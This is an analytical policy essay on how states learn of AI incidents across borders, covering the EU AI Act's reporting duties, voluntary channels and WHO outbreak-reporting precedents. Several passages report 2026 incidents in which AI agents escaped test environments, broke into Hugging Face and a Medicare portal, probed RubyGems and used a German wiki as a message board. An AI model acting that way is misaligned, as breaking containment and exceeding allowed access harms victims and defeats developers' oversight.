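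American agencies sometimes add a "tearline" to a secret report and put a version below it that the recipient may share more widely. Computer security teams use a milder system called the Traffic Light Protocol, in which a colour label shows how widely the recipient may share a message. The home state could prepare a first-day AI notice in the same way, putting the addresses, the times and the name of the leftover program in a part that any affected state may receive. This would be only a partial remedy, because the home state would still decide what to include in that part.

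### What happens when an international body can keep secrets

If the condition above is roughly right, making disclosure less harmful to the discloser should produce more reports. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson tested a similar idea in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), which examines intelligence that states gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about other countries' suspected weapons programmes. States often wanted to expose a violator but feared revealing their sources and methods. Carnegie and Carson found that when the agency became better at protecting such material, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to war crimes, trade and foreign investment, where the sensitive material includes companies' commercial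 data.

This is good evidence that c matters and that an institution can reduce it. In the invented example, a body that halved c from 10 to 5 would lower the threshold for p from 0.4 to 0.15. The evidence is observational, and the end of the Cold War changed much else about nuclear inspection around the same time, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The comparison with AI incidents has a serious weakness. The states that gave intelligence to the nuclear agency were informing on others and wanted the agency to act, so the obstacle was the need for secrecy. A home state would be reporting its own developer's incident. Confidential handling can protect the trade secrets and intelligence methods in its report, but it can't prevent the embarrassment, lawsuits and possible restrictions once the affected state hears what happened. If secrets account for 2 of the 10 units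 the home state loses by reporting, protecting them completely lowers the threshold only to 0.3.

Carnegie and Carson's findings apply better to a third country. Suppose the intelligence service of Country D notices the agent's traffic and works out where it came from. Country D has no developer to protect and may be willing to expose Country A, provided that its surveillance methods stay secret. An international body that could keep them secret might get the facts to Country B without Country A's consent. No such body appears to exist for AI. One drawback, which Carnegie and Carson recognise, is that states with good intelligence would gain influence by choosing which incidents to report to the body.

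### What voluntary channels do well

Governments can create voluntary channels quickly. The United States and China agreed to talk in May 2026 and agreed on an incident channel in September, although agreeing on a channel is easier than operating one. The Council of Europe's convention was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. Officials can also say things in a confidential exchange that they would never put in a formal notification, including that they do not yet understand what happened. Informal exchange may be the only source of information about near misses for some time, because a treaty with a high threshold would leave them out.

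The best argument for voluntary channels is their use in a crisis. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The hotline between Washington and Moscow served a similar purpose on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft heading for the area were going only to investigate. He volunteered this because Soviet commanders might otherwise have misread the flight.

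Silence was dangerous for the sender. Avoiding that danger is a benefit of reporting that the simple formula leaves out, and it can outweigh all the usual drawbacks. Consent therefore works best between states that can hurt each other. Country A has much less to fear from a misunderstanding by Country B.

A government that had ordered an intrusion would also have reason to call it accidental, so the recipient needs evidence it can check. The times, the network addresses and proof that the activity has stopped would be more convincing than an assurance from a senior official.

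A voluntary channel fails if one side refuses to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister. The AI dialogue is attached to the trade talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A dispute over tariffs or chips could therefore close the channel when the two sides most need it. Separate technical contacts, with staff on duty and regular test messages, would be more likely to survive such a dispute.

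Country B can't threaten Country A, but it may have something to trade. The port's server logs record effects that the developer can't see and may need to repair the fault. Country B could offer these logs in return for the matching part of the agent's activity log, and an agreement made before any incident could set the terms.

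## Reporting duties that other states place on the developer

Country B may be able to trade access to its customers as well as its server logs. It can bypass the government of Country A by making direct reporting a condition of serving its market. But this works only while the developer values the market more than it dislikes reporting.

The EU's AI Act is the most developed example of reporting duties placed on foreign developers. The EU first applied it to American developers in the second half of 2026, with mixed results.

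### How the AI Act reaches a foreign developer

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2). A company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). OpenAI is subject to the Act because it offers its models to Europeans, and would be even if it had no staff or property in Europe.

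A developer from outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative there, under Article 54. The representative checks that the developer has met its obligations, keeps copies of its documentation and deals with the authorities, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The main authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office can then write to someone within its own jurisdiction, but the activity logs that would explain an incident usually stay with the developer abroad.

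Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires developers to report incidents, but only for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and to national authorities "as appropriate".

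A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition requires actual harm, so it leaves out near misses, but the harm need not occur in the EU. The port incident might fall outside the definition even if Country B were an EU member. A harbour is probably critical infrastructure, and a blocked booking system is a serious disruption, but it is not irreversible because the ships can sail once engineers have cleaned the server.

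### What the developer must send, and how fast

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies how many days "without undue delay" means, which the Act does not. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way of demonstrating compliance, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying with the Act.

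act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines for a first report:

| Harm | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An agent destroys the control equipment of a power station |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | An agent breaks into a company's internal systems |
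| Death of a person | 10 days | A patient dies after an agent disables a hospital's records |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | An agent's error injures a patient |

The five-day category matters most for the incidents of 2026. The Act's own definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so the Code adds break-ins that might otherwise go unreported because no one can show that they caused a death or destroyed equipment. The category would probably cover the port incident and perhaps the Medicare breach. However, the developer first judges whether a breach is "serious", so a company that wants to avoid reporting one has some room to decide that it wasn't.

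The reporting periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so they would not have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare delay. However, the Code's duty to keep track of relevant information might have led OpenAI to look sooner.

The Commission has published a template for the reports. A first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. The developer notes anything it does not yet know. A root cause analysis can follow later, along with any related patterns the developer has found, such as data on near misses. The developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

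This comes close to the phased reporting that Wei and Heim recommend, and it would answer most of Country B's questions within the first month. It is less useful on the first day, because the template does not specifically call for the network addresses or the name of a leftover program, and even two days is a long time if the agent is still active. The Commission also tells developers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal reserves judgment on whether this will hold in practice, since the office that receives the reports can also start an investigation.

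### What the AI Office can demand

Developers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the AI Office could only engage with them informally until its formal powers began on 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

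The AI Office would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. After that it can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

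The developer can incur that fine without having caused any harm. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". So even if a developer has filed no report, the AI Office can require it to answer questions about an incident the Office hears of from a journalist or a victim, whereas Country B's diplomatic note is only a request.

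In July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office power to inspect AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. Officials can copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data, but under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they can enter only premises in the EU. For logs on a server in California, the AI Office has to rely on the threat of a fine.

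### The separate rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 contains a separate duty to report serious incidents, which people sometimes confuse with the duty in Article 55. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants or controlling a medical device. The reports normally go to national authorities.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, in line with the August 2026 date given in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change that date, but they postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules apply, Article 73 probably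 covers few or no systems.

The amendments also send some of these reports to the AI Office, when the same company makes both the model and the high-risk system. The Office must then promptly inform the authority of the member state where the company or its legal representative is located, which may not be the member state where the harm occurred. If the representative is in Ireland and the hospital is in Portugal, the amendments name only the Irish authority as a recipient.

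### The first reports, and a missing one

On 31 July 2026, two days before the enforcement powers began, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their summer incidents before the public heard. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official as saying that the companies would send more information. Australia, which had no such law, did not receive an email about a June breach until September.

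The contrast between the two incidents is weak evidence that a direct duty makes a difference. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI could hardly have kept that incident from the Commission for long, whereas the victim of the Medicare breach did not yet know about it.

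Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI told the Commission that its agents had used DseWiki, a German site, as a message board. According to ABC Color, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about the incident on 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly confirmed it. He said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Euractiv was citing its own article from earlier in September, so a report may have arrived after that earlier article. Regnier may also have meant a report about something else. Outside researchers had made the incident public before the Commission would confirm that it had any report.

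A clearer case is RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software written in the Ruby language. On 11 September independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May, partly by trying to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw.

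If OpenAI was right that nothing serious had happened, it did not have to file a report, so the missing report does not prove a breach of the Act. But it shows the weakness of a duty that depends on the developer's own assessment. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the Hugging Face case, which it did report, is also the most serious one known.

### From requests to an inquiry

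On 29 August, within a month of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent two sets of formal requests. One went to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The other concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission has not named the recipients of the second set, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has said they included developers of the world's most advanced models.

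By October the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office had judged them insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that one of the questions was whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, which is among the first things an affected state needs to know. The Commission had heard about the incidents by the end of July, and evidently it still lacked a satisfactory answer more than two months later.

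Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that, as of 4 December, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No developer has yet paid a fine for failing to report an AI incident under the Act.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

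Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing their models, and lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether the Act applies then. Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, an unreleased experimental agent can break into a European server without creating a duty to report under Article 55.

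Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who holds a different view. According to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

That is a sensible policy, since an agent does the same damage to a server whether or not it was on sale, but the text does not clearly support it. The exclusion ends when the developer places the model on the market, which means supplying it commercially, and an agent breaking into a server is not commercial supply.

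One better argument for the Commission is that Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act. The Medicare agent was working on the live internet when it found the portal, so its test took place in the real world in the ordinary sense. But the Act defines the phrase more narrowly, as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it meets the Act's requirements. The test of the Hugging Face models fits the phrase less well, because they were in a closed environment that they were not supposed to escape.

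The Act's preamble also supports the Commission's position. Under *Recital 115*, a developer should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and the word "development" suggests that the duty begins before release. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles and cannot override them. The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, also applies across a model's whole life cycle, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

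Alternatively, the Commission could examine the company's risk management rather than the unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market and must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This might support a fine, but it would not settle whether developers must report future escapes.

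Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The facts of the case suggest that the duty to report can depend on which model the agents happen to run on. The agents in this incident ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion for models not yet on the market did not cover it. Had the agents run only on the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it did not have to report the incident. The Medicare agent, by contrast, ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally.

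The lawyers' reading is probably better for a model that has never been on sale and whose test stays, or was meant to stay, inside the company. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, and a ruling would take years. The EU could amend the Act sooner to require any developer with a model on the EU market to report serious incidents from all its models, released or not. Arnold and Llerena argue for a similar change in American law, reasoning that the models developers use internally are often more capable than those they sell and may have fewer safeguards.

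### Developers the duty cannot reach

A developer that offers nothing in the EU has no duty under Article 55. If a company sells only in its home country and its AI agent breaks into a German hospital, the AI Office has no legal basis to fine the company and cannot exclude it from a market it never entered. This gap will grow if more developers reserve their strongest models for themselves or their own government.

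Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists an exception for free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from the duty to report serious incidents. A Chinese company that lets Europeans download a model with systemic risk is therefore formally required to report. But whoever runs a copy has the logs, and Article 55 places no duty on a company that merely runs someone else's model. If the Chinese company earns little in Europe, it has little to lose by ignoring the AI Office.

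The Act also does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an agent working secretly for Country A's armed forces broke into a European port's systems, the EU would have no right to a report. Country A is most likely to keep such incidents secret, so the exclusion removes the developer's direct duty to report where the other routes for getting information are also weakest.

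### When the home state forbids the report

If the home state has ordered the developer to say nothing, the developer will compare the penalties for disobeying each government. The EU can fine it or restrict its products, but the home state can revoke its licences, cancel its government contracts and prosecute its staff, so the developer would probably risk the fine.

Audits of Chinese companies offer the closest precedent. A 2002 US law required the auditors of all companies listed on American stock exchanges to undergo inspection by an American regulator. China refused to let its auditors hand over their files, partly citing state secrecy. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to expel companies from the exchanges if the regulator could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In August 2022 China agreed to inspections, and by December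 the regulator said it had complete access.

A foreign government can therefore overcome a home state's prohibition by threatening to cut off access to its own market. In this case, however, the threat came from the country with the world's largest capital market, and the agreement took two years from the threat and twenty from the original law. The agreement covered routine inspections that both sides could plan, so it would not have helped anyone who needed a particular file by the next morning.

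A home state can also let its developer report but retaliate against the government that demands the report. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under its digital competition rules, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. A quietly filed report is unlikely to provoke such a reaction, but a fine for failing to file one might. Trade threats would therefore weaken enforcement first, and developers would start to ignore the duty once they no longer expected a fine.

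The dispute over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, shows how much formal powers matter. The EU asked for access for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026. At one point the company declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Regnier said then that the Commission would secure access, if necessary, once its enforcement powers began in August. Until that date, the Commission could do little more than ask, despite the EU's market of some 450 million people.

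### Twenty governments without a frontier developer

Few other governments have even that much. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the EU and nineteen countries that matter in AI but have no frontier developer of their own. It tests each reporting rule for four elements: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. A rule that lacks any one of these is hard to enforce.

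Eight of the twenty jurisdictions imposed no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had no such duty in national law, but EU law applies there directly. Among the rest, the duties rarely apply to the company that built the model.

| Jurisdiction | Who reports | What is missing for a foreign developer |
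|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | A deadline in the Act itself; the voluntary Code supplies one |
| South Korea | Financial companies | The guidelines are voluntary and do not cover developers |
| India | Online intermediaries, for material that another law already makes reportable | The binding duty does not cover developers |
| Japan | Public bodies and their suppliers | The duty stays within government procurement |
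| Brazil | Courts that use generative AI, within 72 hours | A bill that would reach developers has not passed |

Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for developers to report serious AI incidents, and none anywhere in their sample to report near misses. Reluctance to regulate does not fully explain this gap. South Korea has binding rules for developers of large models above a computing threshold, but those rules included no channel for reporting incidents when the survey closed at the end of July. A draft notice that might add one was out for consultation. Australia's plan for rapid notification came after the survey and would be a significant addition if parliament passes it.

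Some governments try to save effort by using an existing reporting channel, such as the one for data breaches or financial crime. The regulator then has staff and powers from the start, but the channel's original conditions for requiring a report still apply. If an AI agent leaks no personal data and interrupts no service, the old rules may not require a report, however alarming the agent's behaviour was.

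Smaller countries also have to consider whether the developer would leave. In 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law, even though Canada is a rich country of 40 million people. An incident report costs a company far less than payments to a whole industry, so a modest duty, such as giving the government a copy of whatever the developer has already sent to the EU, is less likely to drive the developer away. Large fines or criminal penalties would increase the risk of it leaving.

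Small countries can't count on the EU's rules to protect them indirectly. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about this. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans. Others reply that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so every customer benefits. The second group is probably right about detecting incidents, and the first about reporting them. If the Code leads OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely, OpenAI will also detect more incidents in Country B. But it will report them to Brussels, and it can do so without telling Country B anything.

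### Can the EU pass a report on?

The AI Office could become a useful source for other governments, because it may hold reports about harm far outside Europe. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If it had treated the incident as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, it would have had to report it to the AI Office by 17 August, 24 days before Services Australia received its email. No such report appears in the public accounts, and OpenAI could have argued that its experimental model was exempt.

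Under Article 78, AI Office officials who handle a report must protect trade secrets, security interests and continuing investigations. Article 78(5) says the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in a non-EU country if they have an agreement with that country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision because the AI Office may soon know things about American developers that the US government does not.

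The provision permits sharing but does not require it. A country with no confidentiality agreement cannot use it, and no such agreement specifically for AI incidents appears to be public. It also refers to regulatory authorities, which would make it harder to use for a country without an AI regulator. Country B would need to negotiate an agreement and name a recipient before any information could be shared.

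The AI Office could probably send Country B a short warning containing the urgent first-day facts without an agreement, and withhold the root-cause analysis. Those facts are hardly trade secrets, and Article 78 leaves intact any powers authorities already have to issue warnings, including across borders. But the AI Office has no duty to send a warning, and it may hesitate if it is about to open proceedings against the developer or if the EU is in a trade dispute with the United States. Country B would then have to wait for the AI Office to decide, as it had waited for Country A.

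## Disease outbreaks: what the WHO can do when a government is silent

When a government suspects an epidemic that another country hasn't reported, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can act on the rumour. It can ask the other country's government about it, require a reply by a deadline, and warn other countries if that government won't cooperate. No international body has these powers over AI incidents.

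The WHO's powers come from the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement with 197 parties. Amendments bind every party that does not object by a deadline. States rewrote the Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and amended them in June 2024, after COVID-19. The WHO lists the amended text as current since 19 September 2025.

### What a government must report

Article 6 of the WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* requires a government to assess health events on its territory and notify the WHO of any that may become an international emergency within 24 hours of the assessment. The notification goes through a national office that must be reachable at all times. Australia lacked an equivalent when OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am. The first message can be incomplete, because the government must follow it with laboratory results, case numbers and other details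 as it gets them.

The weakness of the 24-hour deadline for notifying the WHO is that it starts only once national authorities have assessed the event. They are supposed to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a well-run government should notify the WHO within three days of its health ministry receiving a report. But a local official who delays passing on a report also delays the assessment, and therefore the deadline. Developers' reporting deadlines have a similar flaw when they run from the discovery of an incident.

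An annex to the Regulations tells governments what to notify. Four diseases are always on the list: smallpox, polio, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, the government answers four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

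An event is notifiable if the answer to at least two of the annex's questions is yes. Nobody needs to have died or fallen ill, since the annex's examples of serious impact include an event that poses a significant risk even though doctors have found few or no human cases. Requests for more information from foreign officials or international media are one sign of a risk of restrictions, so they can help make an event notifiable.

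The test is flexible, but different officials can apply it differently. George and Sadat (2021), in *Conclusions and Recommendations of the Project on the World Health Organization*, cite studies in which the test did not lead to agreement about which events are notifiable. They warn of missed events and false alarms, and want clearer definitions of "serious" and "unusual". The 2024 amendments instead added an example, so governments must now apply the test to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. The first COVID-19 patients fit that description. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, point out that such clusters probably qualified for the test before the amendments.

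### Which steps need the government's consent

| Step | What the WHO can do | Does it need the government's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports (Article 9) | Use information from doctors, scientists, journalists or other governments | No |
| Ask for verification (Article 10) | Require a first reply, and whatever information is available, within 24 hours | No, but it depends on the government to answer |
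| Investigate on site (Article 10) | Offer to help, including with a team of experts | Yes |
| Warn other governments (Articles 10 and 11) | Send them, in confidence, what they need in order to respond | No, but it must consult the government |
| Declare an emergency (Article 12) | Decide after hearing the government and an expert committee | No |

Other governments also have a duty to report. If a traveller arrives with a dangerous infection, or a contaminated shipment turns up, the receiving country should tell the WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. This duty covers only cases, disease carriers and goods that cross a border, so it does not require a government to report what its spies learn about an outbreak abroad.

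Before acting on an unofficial report, the WHO must consult the government concerned and try to get it to verify the report. It must offer to collaborate with that government as soon as it receives information about a possible emergency. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, the WHO "should" share the information it has with other countries, where before 2024 the text said "may". Phelan and Gostin regard the new word as deliberate encouragement but not an obligation, which the Regulations express with "shall".

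When a government reports an outbreak itself, the WHO generally cannot circulate the report to all countries until certain conditions apply, such as confirmed international spread or evidence that control measures are likely to fail. This protection doesn't cover reports from unofficial sources, so a government that expects the news to leak has a reason to notify the WHO first.

Declaring an emergency is the clearest case of a decision that a government cannot veto. If the WHO's Director-General and the government do not agree within 48 hours, the question goes to the expert committee. The government can present its views but cannot have the meeting postponed, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

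The WHO can't enter a country, seize samples or fine anyone. The 2024 amendments created a committee of states to oversee how governments apply the Regulations, but it can only advise. The WHO's constitution lets states take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but George and Sadat found that no state had used this route to enforce the Regulations.

### SARS: a disease the rules did not cover

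SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. On 10 February 2003 the WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people there. The WHO asked the Chinese government about it, and the government reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day.

China broke no international reporting rule by staying silent about SARS in early 2003, because the International Health Regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO had no clear power to press for more information, and its experts waited until early April for permission to visit Guangdong. By then an infected doctor had stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests had carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Most of what the world learned about SARS in March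 came from hospitals in those places.

In April 2003 a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals were treating far more SARS patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised the city's case count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. SARS killed 774 people worldwide. The 2005 International Health Regulations extended governments' duty to report to cover previously unknown diseases, and expressly let the WHO use unofficial sources such as emails.

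### COVID-19: a prompt question and a thin answer

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan send hospitals notices about an unexplained pneumonia, and copies leak online |
| 31 December | The city publishes a notice of 27 cases; the WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks the Chinese government for verification |
| 3 January | The government replies with information about 44 cases |
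| 5 January | The WHO publishes its first outbreak notice |
| 11 January | A Chinese research team publishes the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |

Phelan and Gostin stress that the WHO learned of the outbreak from unofficial sources, not from a Chinese notification. In that respect the 2005 reform worked. The WHO asked China about the outbreak within a day of hearing of it, whereas in 2003 the first rumours had taken weeks to reach the WHO. China took two days to answer instead of the required one, a minor breach compared with what the answer left out.

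Chinese laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before 11 January. Without the sequence, other countries could not build a reliable test. The government also described the virus as "SARS-like", which Phelan and Gostin say misleadingly suggested that it did not spread easily between people. The deadline had produced a reply, but nobody outside China could check whether it was complete.

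China's failure combined all three situations that an affected state needs to distinguish. In December the central government may not have known much, because local officials controlled the early information. In January it knew more than it told the WHO. It also forbade others to speak. Police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors for spreading rumours, and on 3 January the national health commission ordered laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission. The team that released the genome did so without official approval.

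The WHO praised the Chinese government while its staff complained in private about missing data, the Associated Press reported in June 2020. It avoided putting more public pressure on Beijing because it wanted to send experts to China and needed an invitation, which a public accusation might have put at risk. An international body for AI incidents would have the same difficulty if it relied on the home state for the developer's logs.

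### Marburg: a public warning despite a denial

Tanzania in January 2025 is a better example of the WHO using its powers against a government's wishes. On 10 January the WHO received reports from sources inside the country about suspected cases of Marburg virus disease, a haemorrhagic fever similar to Ebola, in the north-western region of Kagera. It alerted other governments confidentially on 13 January and published a warning the next day, listing nine suspected cases and eight deaths.

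Tanzania's health minister replied that all the suspected patients had tested negative. On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan, standing beside the WHO's Director-General, confirmed that a patient had tested positive. The outbreak ended in March with two confirmed and eight probable cases, all fatal.

Other governments therefore had a warning a week before Tanzania confirmed the disease. The minister who first denied the outbreak may have believed the test results, since early tests can miss an infection. The WHO could warn others without deciding whether the government was mistaken or hiding something, because the Regulations depend on the size of the risk. A similar rule would be useful for AI incidents, where it is even harder to tell from outside what a government knows.

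In 2019 Tanzania showed that a government can prevent the WHO from verifying a suspected outbreak by withholding samples. That September, the WHO heard unofficially that a woman who died in Dar es Salaam might have had Ebola. The government said there was no Ebola in the country but would not send samples for a second test elsewhere. The WHO published a statement complaining about the lack of information, but could do little else without the samples. No larger outbreak followed, which suggests that the government's answer may well have been true, but other countries had to act for weeks without knowing whether it was.

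### Has reporting become faster?

The best-known measurement comes from *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010), in which Emily Chan and colleagues studied 281 outbreaks that the WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. They estimated that the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to about 14, and that the time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. It is hard to say how much of this improvement the Regulations caused. The new text took effect only in June 2007, and over the study period the internet spread, laboratories improved, and automated systems began to scan local news for signs of disease.

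When Chan and colleagues looked at each WHO region separately, only the Western Pacific, which includes China, showed a statistically significant improvement in the speed of discovery. The sample also contains only outbreaks that the WHO eventually verified, so it would not include any that a government successfully concealed.

Noticing the outbreak often appears to be the slow step in more recent figures. Bochner and colleagues (2023) examined 41 outbreaks and similar events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, against targets of seven days to detect an event, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven days to complete the first response. Health workers detected 54% of the events on time and notified the authorities on time in 71%. Only 27% met all three targets. These reports were made within each country, so they do not measure how willing governments were to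 tell the WHO.

In *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop used data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to study why some reports come late. She found that some governments were unwilling to report promptly because they expected trade and travel barriers to follow. Poor laboratories and a lack of trained staff, which many experts had blamed for the delays, also mattered. Better surveillance alone would therefore not solve the problem, and could even give a government more outbreaks to hide.

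### What happens to countries that report

Governments that report an outbreak have good reason to expect barriers to trade and travel. After India reported plague in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and stopped buying Indian goods. The outbreak killed fewer than 60 people but cost the country well over a billion dollars. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, nearly a quarter of the WHO's member states imposed travel bans or other measures that the organisation had not recommended.

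A country that reports an outbreak can face travel bans, as South Africa did after reporting Omicron. Its scientists quickly identified the new variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the country reported it to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a halt to flights from southern Africa the next day, and the United States and the EU followed within days. These bans fell on the countries that had looked for the variant and reported it, although it was already in Europe. Dutch laboratories later found it in a sample from 19 November, five days before South Africa's report. Phelan and Gostin argue that such restrictions hamper the response to an outbreak and give governments an incentive to delay reporting the next one.

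South Africa reported anyway, perhaps because concealment was unlikely to work. Laboratories in several countries were sequencing the virus, and some would have found the variant within days. South African scientists were also used to publishing their results openly. A government with fewer independent scientists and an outbreak that others were unlikely to detect might not have reported it.

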